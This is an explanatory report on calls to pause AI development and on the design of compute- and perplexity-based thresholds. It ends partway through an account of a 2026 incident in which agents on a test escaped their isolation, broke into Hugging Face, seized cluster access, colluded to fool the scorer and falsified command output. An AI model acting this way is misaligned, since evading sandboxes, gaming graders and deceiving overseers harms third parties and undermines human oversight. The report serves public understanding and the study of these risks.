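# Calls for a pause on giant AI experiments and for global AI summits: the arguments, and whether research spread over many laboratories can be governed

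## The two letters of spring 2023 and what they asked for

Calls for a pause in AI development propose that the organisations building the most capable AI systems stop training more capable ones for a limited time, so that safety research and law can catch up. The best known is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The letter, dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, asked all AI laboratories to train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament responded with a letter asking for a global summit instead. Both ideas still have support. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than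 1,200 employees of leading AI companies backed a petition for an international framework that could slow development.

### How developers make a large model

GPT-4 is a large language model, the kind of program behind the chatbot ChatGPT. It contains billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces in reply to an input. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model further, using example answers, human ratings and practice on tasks whose results a computer can check, so that it follows instructions and gets better at working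 through problems. In 2023 pretraining used nearly all of the computation, but post-training's share has grown since.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of text

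The six stands for two operations per parameter to make a prediction and roughly four more to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion fragments therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so compute is an attractive measure for anyone who wants to regulate AI. But researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations, which they call algorithmic progress. If a new method halves the compute that some ability requires, a laboratory working under a fixed compute limit can build what the limit used to rule out.

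A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but has long since stopped being one. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's weights.

### The pause letter, clause by clause

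According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Everyone else saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign.

Before requesting a pause, "Pause Giant AI Experiments" argues that AI systems that compete with human intelligence could pose profound risks, and that nobody is planning for them with the care they need because the laboratories are in an "out-of-control race". It concludes that developers should build powerful systems only once they have good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with more confidence required where the possible effects are greater. The institute then quoted OpenAI, which had recently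 written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of the compute they use. "That point is now", the institute replied. On this reading, OpenAI had already accepted the principle, and only the timing was in dispute.

The request was addressed to "all AI labs", but it affected very few of them, since hardly any could train a model more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute described the audience as "a very small pool of actors". The request covered only the training of such models, so companies could keep selling and using the systems they already had, including GPT-4.

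"More powerful than GPT-4" is harder to define. When asked, the institute said that most researchers consider the total computation used in a training run a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It didn't propose a figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.

The letter asked for a pause of at least six months but set no maximum and no explicit test for starting again. The institute conceded within days that the governance work it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Its main hope for the six months was the more modest one that competing companies would agree on how to proceed more safely.

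The pause was also to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". These conditions matter because a laboratory that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and one that stops because a rival has promised to do the same needs a way to check that promise. The letter names no inspector and describes no method of inspection. That April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he gave no date, and competitors had no way to confirm what he said.

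The institute wanted the laboratories to pause voluntarily. If they could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". It did not specify which governments should act, under what law, or how long they should wait.

During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, overseen by independent auditors and strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would turn their research towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. The Future of Life Institute also wanted them to help policymakers build a system of governance, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, marks that identify synthetic content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. On 12 April the institute published a brief for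 governments, *Policymaking In The Pause* (2023), whose recommendations include mandatory third-party audits for certain systems and regulation of access to computing power. Much of this agenda does not depend on a pause, since a government could set up a regulator or change liability law while training continued.

The institute added that it did not want "a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from the race to ever larger and less predictable models. It cited other technologies that society had restricted, such as human cloning, as precedents. The limited scope made the request easier to defend, but it would also have let algorithmic progress continue, because thousands of researchers who had never trained anything near the size of GPT-4 could have kept improving methods.

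### The reply from the European Parliament

Twelve members of the European Parliament signed the second letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*, which MLex's *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems* (2023) dates to 17 April. All twelve were then working on the AI Act, the European Union's draft law on artificial intelligence. Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who were in charge of steering the bill through Parliament, headed the list. Five political groups, from the Greens to the European Conservatives and Reformists, had at least two signatories each.

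The Commission had designed the AI Act around specific high-risk uses of AI, but a general-purpose model has no single use. This was one reason the twelve, who were working on the bill, wrote their letter. They now thought that powerful systems that people can adapt to many purposes needed a complementary set of rules, and they promised to include those rules in the Act.

The EU lawmakers described the institute's letter as a call for a six-month moratorium, which blurs its first request, to the laboratories, with its fallback, to governments. They shared some of the letter's concerns and disagreed with some of its "more alarmist statements", without saying which. They accepted its core message, which they took to be the need for "significant political attention". *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023), a Reuters report in the Inquirer, has them calling for "significant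 political action", a stronger phrase than the one in their own letter.

The members of the European Parliament mainly asked Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and Joe Biden, then president of the United States, to convene a high-level global summit to agree on preliminary principles for the development, control and deployment of very powerful AI. They wanted the Trade and Technology Council, a standing forum of EU and US officials, to settle an agenda at its next meeting. They also wanted the European Parliament and the US Congress involved, since legislators would have to turn any principles into law. They asked other countries, "including non-democratic ones", to show restraint, and companies to be more open with regulators and make sure they kept control of what they were building.

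If everyone had followed the institute's plan, certain training runs would have stopped within days, and the public would have known which companies had complied. If everyone had followed the parliamentarians' plan instead, officials would have met and agreed on a text while every training run continued. A summit can therefore achieve what it set out to do without slowing anything down. It is also much easier to get, because no company has to give anything up. And it starts with the officials who could bind all the laboratories at once, whereas the institute called on governments only if the companies failed to act.

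The two sides did not treat each other as opponents. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is president of the institute, told Reuters he was "delighted" with the reply and said a key goal of his letter had been to "mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". He responded to the charge of alarmism by saying the members could think what they liked "as long as they do the right thing".

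### Who signed the pause letter, and what they expected

Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The institute counted 27,565 by 5 May and more than 30,000 by September. Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters or malicious actors added false names, so the institute tightened its checks.

Bengio and Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The institute's selection of prominent signatories also includes the chief executive of Stability AI and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It includes nobody who ran OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the companies whose agreement a pause would have needed most.

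The best evidence on why people signed comes from Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*. The two MIT students emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all the early ones with MIT connections. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke with 21 signatories in person or remotely.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the prominent names gave the letter a chance of public impact. The group agreed that AI development was going too fast. They worried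 about misinformation, lost jobs, the concentration of power in a few companies, and the release of systems whose inner workings nobody understands. Most did not share the fear of human extinction that many readers took from the letter.

Several signatories hoped the letter would reach companies or regulators. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought it gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". The roboticist Alan Winfield said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not.

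This was a paper for a university course, without peer review, and about three quarters of the people contacted did not contribute. The conversations took place in late April, when it was already fairly clear that no pause was coming, so participants could easily have remembered expecting less than they really had. Even so, the organisers' accounts agree with it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people responded. Tegmark said in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". His aim was to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence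 of how many experts thought the pause workable, though it is probably better evidence of how many were uneasy about the pace.

### The six months that followed

No laboratory paused its work. Gizmodo (2023) described OpenAI continuing to develop newer models while Meta and Amazon moved resources into AI, and Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the work was "still charging ahead" in September. A year after publication, the Future of Life Institute (2024) acknowledged that the pause had not happened.

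Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives had not halted their work because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". In May, according to Fortune (2023), Bengio had called the companies' competitive strategy "unhealthy". The institute had already supposed, in its answers of 31 March, that the companies would like a pause but felt pressure to keep going, and it argued that a public commitment by all of them would remove the pressure. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers told Struckman and Kupiec that such a commitment was unlikely because the companies did not trust one another to keep it.

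The explanation is plausible, but six months of inaction cannot confirm it. A company that wanted to stop but feared its rivals would have behaved the same way as one that saw no need to stop. Knowing which kind of company it was matters for what to try next, because better verification would help only the one that wanted to stop. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and had damaged their credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

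Politicians were more receptive than laboratories. By September the US Congress had held hearings on large-scale AI risks, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, and the British government was preparing a summit on frontier AI for 1 and 2 November. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director and the letter's organiser, called the voluntary commitments "not nearly up to the task". He was "pretty hopeful" about the summit and now considered it the best bet for "slowing down" AI development. He thought it "absolutely critical" that China take a leading part.

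## What counts as a pause and where the line is drawn

Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but the company was still improving GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute had not made clear whether that kind of work had to stop. Even an inspector who confirmed Altman's statement could not have determined whether OpenAI was pausing.

A pause is a temporary halt to a defined kind of AI work, with a condition or date for ending it. A complete proposal specifies what work stops, whom the halt binds, what triggers it, how long it lasts, what ends it, and who checks compliance. If a proposal leaves any of these open, each company can choose the answer that suits it.

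### Four requests, six questions

PauseAI, a campaign group that Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, kept the institute's GPT-4 threshold but replaced the six-month limit with a condition. It wants governments to stop companies from training general-purpose systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers know how to build them safely and the public can keep them under democratic control. It thinks any country can start alone, but its goal is a treaty and an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would approve large training runs. PauseAI would count a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10¹² parameters, if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or if its capabilities exceed GPT-4's.

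The Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably and strong public buy-in.

The employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July asked for much less. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. They set no limit or date. In his AI newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz pointed out that people could sign the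 letter even if they thought it was too early to slow down.

| | Six-month pause (2023) | PauseAI | Superintelligence prohibition (2025) | Pacing (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training of general-purpose systems beyond GPT-4's level | Development of superintelligence | Nothing yet |
| Whom it binds | All AI laboratories | Companies in participating countries, eventually under a treaty | Everyone | Nobody yet |
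| Trigger | None: starts at once | None: starts at once | None: starts at once | A later decision to slow down |
| Length | At least six months | Indefinite | Indefinite | Open |
| What ends it | No explicit test | Proven safety and democratic control | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Open |
| Who checks | No named inspector | An international agency | No named inspector | Unknown: the tools do not exist yet |

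A laboratory that paused only for the minimum period requested in the 2023 letter could have resumed in late September, even if no safety concern had been resolved. Under PauseAI's plan, it might never resume, because researchers may never learn how to build such systems safely. Supporters can reply that in that case it should not resume. The superintelligence prohibition makes resumption harder still, because the public could reject a system even if every scientist considered it safe.

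The prohibition stops very little today. A company could accept it in full and immediately start training its next model, as long as it didn't expect that model to be superintelligent. Somebody would have to decide which training runs are likely to produce superintelligence, and the Statement gives no figure or test for this.

Pacing also requires someone to draw a line. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs "above a specified capability level". If a pacing agreement held every laboratory at one level for a year, those already at that level would in practice have paused. The only difference between pacing and a series of short pauses may therefore be how long each stop lasts.

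### Compute thresholds in law

"More powerful than GPT-4" can mean trained with more compute or more capable. Legislators have mostly used compute to set the threshold.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. By the 6 × parameters × fragments rule, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion fragments of text. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above it must publish safety information about them, and those with annual revenue over $500 million have further duties. President Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training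 runs above the same figure to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

None of these rules stops anyone from training anything. A developer that crosses the line takes on some duties and carries on.

Regulators like compute because companies have to reserve chips in advance, so they know roughly how much they will use before they start. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that governments can detect and measure large amounts of compute and deny people access to it, and that very few companies make the hardware. Ideas and datasets are hard to detect, measure or withhold. They also warned that badly scoped rules could damage privacy and concentrate power. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that many policy proposals refer broadly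 to "advanced systems" or "systems with dangerous capabilities", and argues that a compute figure would clarify whom they cover. A compute figure could also clarify whom a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" would cover.

Only outside estimates exist for the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how developers train AI models, estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By that estimate, a pause law using Europe's threshold would have forbidden another model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, while one using California's would have allowed models with up to five times as much.

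A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. GPT-4 was the first model known to Epoch to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch had counted more than 30. A regulator that only wants reports from the frontier can raise the threshold periodically. Raising it is a much bigger step for a pause, because that ends the pause for every model between the old figure and the new one. But if the threshold stays fixed, the pause will bind more and more developers who are nowhere near the frontier as chips get cheaper.

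### Four hard cases

The compute reading and the capability reading often agree. Whether a pause works depends on the cases where they don't.

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text. Training it on 14.8 trillion fragments took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek reported a score of 88.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. One exam is weak evidence, especially since developers run it themselves and its questions circulate online. But if the scores are even roughly right, a pause defined by compute could have allowed DeepSeek to train a model about as capable as GPT-4.

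A pause defined by capability would cover DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek would not have known that when it started. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers often find out what a model can do only after they have built it. They can test saved copies during training and stop when the scores get too high, but this underestimates the finished model if some abilities appear only after post-training. Somebody also has to choose the tests and decide whether a model that beats GPT-4 at mathematics but writes worse prose is more powerful.

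**Further post-training of an existing model.** OpenAI seems to have come close to leaving GPT-4's pretraining alone and putting all its effort into what came after. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, in a graph of pretraining quality that OpenAI published that November. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to models that reason at length. The comparison is not fully reliable. OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments during those years, possibly without correcting for it, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but allows that it's possible.

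A rule that counted each training run separately would allow most further training of existing models. If a rule instead added all later training to the original total, and the limit were exactly GPT-4's compute, any further training of GPT-4 would exceed it, including the safety training the institute wanted laboratories to do during the pause. A rule based on capability would allow safety training as long as the model's test scores did not rise. But the institute also wanted existing systems to become more accurate, and a more accurate model will usually score higher.

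A developer can use more computation when a model answers, either by letting it write out thousands of intermediate steps first or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Neither method changes the model's weights. Producing each fragment of text takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 100,000 fragments of reasoning uses 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a billionth of what was used to train GPT-4. A limit on training compute doesn't cover this computation, even if the extra reasoning lets the model solve problems it used to fail.

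Testers would see the improvement, but their verdict would depend on how long they let the model work. Without further training, the same model might perform below GPT-4's level with a short time limit and well above it with a long one. A capability threshold therefore has to specify the time limit used in testing, and a developer could still sell the model with a longer limit.

A company could get around a compute limit by splitting one project into several runs. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, it can train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, save the weights and declare the project finished. It can then start a second project from the saved weights, and later a third, each with the same amount of compute. Each run is legal, but the final model has had 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

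The EU counts a model's training compute cumulatively, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, and California counts later modifications as well as the original run. The technical *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the pause letter's organiser, Aguirre, go further. They count every computation whose result could have changed a particular output of the model, a set they call the "compute causal graph". This includes earlier runs, the computation used to produce the output, and the training of any other model whose outputs the developer used as training data. On a strict reading, it also includes the training of other companies' chatbots, because web text now contains a great deal of their writing, so any usable rule needs a cut-off. Capability tests avoid this problem because they examine the final model, however many runs went into it.

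Compute is the better measure for deciding in advance which developers need monitoring, but capability is closer to what people are worried about. The EU partly combines the two. Its compute threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. This works tolerably for a duty to report, where a mistake means some extra paperwork. A misplaced threshold in a pause would either shut down a harmless project or allow the kind of model the pause was meant to prevent, so a threshold borrowed from existing law would have greater consequences than its drafters intended.

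### OpenAI's proposal to measure prediction instead

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a measure that falls between compute and capability. The company's chief scientist set out the idea on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made it a company position (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

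OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles. The first is to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, though the limits could move as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. These thresholds would be based on perplexity "used alongside other evaluations". The test for passing the first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning whether people can reliably oversee what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

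Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes writing that the model has not seen and records the probability it gave to each fragment that actually came next. Researchers usually report the logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability given to each correct fragment)

N is the number of fragments, and lower scores are better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to resolve open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct fragment rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects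 that in this range current auditing methods will get worse and models will become more aware of being tested. He therefore wants a limit that developers agree not to cross until monitoring has caught up.

He favours perplexity, arguing that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. If that's right, the score should track progress from better methods as well as from more chips, whether people or AI systems did the research. A compute limit misses progress from better methods. For this reason, a staff member at METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

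A line based on a model's prediction score also has a practical advantage over capability tests, because developers can forecast the score. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final score on internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A laboratory could therefore have a fair idea before starting a run whether it would cross the line, and could watch the score fall during training and stop in time. It can't forecast which abilities will appear at which score. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted where abilities would fall on OpenAI's graph.

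Perplexity handles two of the hard cases well and two badly. It would catch a small model that predicts better than a large one, and a developer would gain nothing by splitting a project into several runs if the final model got the same score. But it reflects almost none of the gains made after pretraining. In a passage that Mint's *Explained* quotes, Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, "does not reduce perplexity" although it causes "a drastic increase in capabilities". If Mowshowitz has read OpenAI's graph correctly, a limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would still have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made over the next two and a half years. The "other evaluations" would have to cover that progress, and OpenAI has not said what they are.

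Comparing laboratories is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more fragments per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give some word a probability of one quarter. One treats the word as a single fragment and scores 1.39 per fragment. The other splits it in half, gives each half a probability of one half, and scores 0.69 per fragment. They predict the word equally well, but the second looks far closer to the limit. Defenders of the proposal replied that this was easy to adjust for, and they have a point, since a tester can divide by the number of characters instead of fragments. Differences in training data would be harder to correct for, because a laboratory that trains on a lot of code will do well on a test made of code.

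Even with one laboratory, it would be hard to decide how far apart to set the thresholds. No model can reach zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Mint quotes Pachocki's warning that near this limit "smaller gains on perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence". A step from 0.70 to 0.68 might then matter more than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

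Companies might also cheat. They normally want their scores to look good, but a limit would give them a reason to make their models look worse than they are. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that a developer could surely raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that a laboratory could sabotage its result on a particular dataset, but thought most other measures were easier to game. Stein-Perlman's larger objection was that limits on finished models allow research to continue, so methods keep improving. He would rather cap the compute companies can use, while Davidmanheim preferred to stop all training until there are agreed rules.

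OpenAI's plan amounts to a conditional pause, which would begin whenever a developer reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. But PYMNTS reports that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. He offered a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors as an example of what would let developers continue, but did not say exactly what would be required or who would verify it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted, citing Reuters. The statement of 30 November supplied none of these details. For now, a rival could not even check the scores OpenAI has published, because the company calculated them on private code from its own codebase.

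## The case for a pause

A threshold settles where developers would have to stop, but they also need a reason to stop there. The Future of Life Institute gave its reasons in a few sentences of the 2023 letter, and most later calls for a pause rest on much the same ones. They amount to an argument with four premises:

1. AI systems beyond the line could do harm too large to correct afterwards.
2. People's ability to understand and control these systems lags behind what the systems can do.
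3. Extra time would narrow that gap.
4. No developer can take that time alone.

If all four premises are true, every developer that could train systems beyond the line should stop at the same time, under a commitment that binds them all. They should resume only once people understand and control such systems well enough to manage the risk. The premises do not determine where the line should be or how long the pause should last. Someone could accept all four and still put the line far above GPT-4, the institute's choice, or want a pause of thirty years instead of the institute's six months.

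The claim about harm only has to show that an irreversible disaster is possible at the chosen line, not that one is likely. Developers usually make software safer by releasing it and fixing what goes wrong, which works only if someone can still correct the problem after the first serious failure. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, defended this approach in Fast Company Middle East's *Is the letter calling for a pause on AI an impossible ask?*, using Microsoft's Bing chatbot as his example. He said Microsoft had not tested it enough and after a few days had to limit how many questions people could ask in a row.

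The claim about control is about how fast understanding of AI is growing relative to AI's capabilities. If understanding were poor but catching up without a pause, there would be much less need to stop. For extra time to help, researchers must be able to make progress without training models beyond the pause's limit, and must make more progress than they would have made anyway. The last premise is the reason everyone has to stop together, since without it the argument would only support each company restraining itself.

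The premises fit together as a comparison of expected costs. Let p be the probability of an irreparable disaster if training continues, and q the probability if developers pause first. Let H be the harm such a disaster would do, and C the cost of the pause, including the benefits it delays and any new risks it creates. The pause is worth having if:

(p − q) × H > C

Suppose a pause would lower the probability of disaster from 2% to 1.5%. It would then be worth any cost below one two-hundredth of the harm a disaster would cause. If that harm is very large, even a small reduction in risk can justify an expensive pause. But if a pause would not lower the probability, this argument fails however large the harm. Nobody has reliable figures for the probability with or without a pause. The institute responded by putting the burden of proof on developers, while someone who starts from the usual presumption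 in favour of new technology would put it on those who predict disaster.

### Harm that nobody could correct

In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed with the institute that misinformation, safety and effects on work were among the main risks of AI. But they thought its letter focused on a speculative version of each risk and ignored the version already hurting people.

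The institute feared a flood of machine-made propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the hard part of propaganda is distributing it, and that a bigger problem was people trusting fluent but wrong text. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. The institute also feared that machines would take all the jobs. The two critics doubted that GPT-4's exam results showed much about its usefulness at work, and were more concerned that companies had built image generators from artists' work without paying them. On safety, they pointed to chatbots that leaked confidential data and to assistants that attackers could soon hijack. A pause in training would not fix any of these problems, because models already in use caused them.

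The institute had cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, as part of its evidence. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, among them the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft" and the concentration of power in a few hands. Their statement, which Gebru's research institute published on 31 March (DAIR, 2023), called for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". A pause would also leave the same people in control of AI. Two months after the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding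 Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

Most of this criticism is compatible with the premise, since CNET's errors can matter even if some later system could do irreparable harm. The two concerns conflict only if attention to one reduces attention to the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Hoes said only, in the University of Zurich's announcement, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured what people worry about after reading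 headlines, but Narayanan and Kapoor were also complaining about resources and political will. The two concerns could still compete for a legislature's time, which is more limited than people's capacity for worry.

Their other criticism does bear on the premise. They accused the institute of exaggerating what the models could do and so making the companies' products look more impressive than they were. This was largely fair in 2023. The institute cited OpenAI's own technical report and a paper on early experiments with GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive", but neither showed that the next model could do irreparable harm.

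Supporters can answer that nobody should expect direct evidence of an irreparable disaster before it happens. That's true, but it would also justify stopping any technology for which somebody can describe a final catastrophe. The premise needs a plausible route from a more capable model to a situation people can't recover from. For most supporters that route is loss of control, so it is more useful to examine how well people can control models today than to look for direct evidence of disaster.

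### Whether control lags behind capability

Since GPT-4, developers have released many far more capable models, and none has caused the catastrophe that the institute feared. The sceptic asks why so little has gone wrong if no one could "understand, predict, or reliably control" such systems. As far as anyone can tell, a pause at GPT-4's level would not have prevented any disaster, so the threshold proposed in 2023 was too low for its main purpose.

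The absence of a catastrophe so far is strong evidence only against large risks. If each of ten successive generations of models had carried a 30% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all ten would have been under 3%. If the chance was 2% each time, all ten would be safe about 82% of the time, so a safe record is very weak evidence against a risk of that size. It is even weaker evidence about later generations if the risk rises with capability.

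The record also consists mostly of models that companies chose to release, but a serious failure in July 2026 came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release to the public.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require exploiting software flaws. The models ran as agents, meaning each worked through many steps on its own with access to a computer. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions without human direction and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained limited private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, also without human direction.

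OpenAI invited staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts, including Fortune (2026), had reported that they were searching Hugging Face for answers to the test. The agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so breaking into another company did not improve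 their score.

OpenAI's findings about the causes are not reassuring. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible, and some tried riskier methods as they worked longer. Elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training had then rewarded it. Some agents refused to join. Another stopped because it had no authorisation to attack a real company, but resumed after a different agent posted "GO".

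Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But agents had falsified some of the recorded command output in more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, apparently to try out the technique on a small scale.

OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

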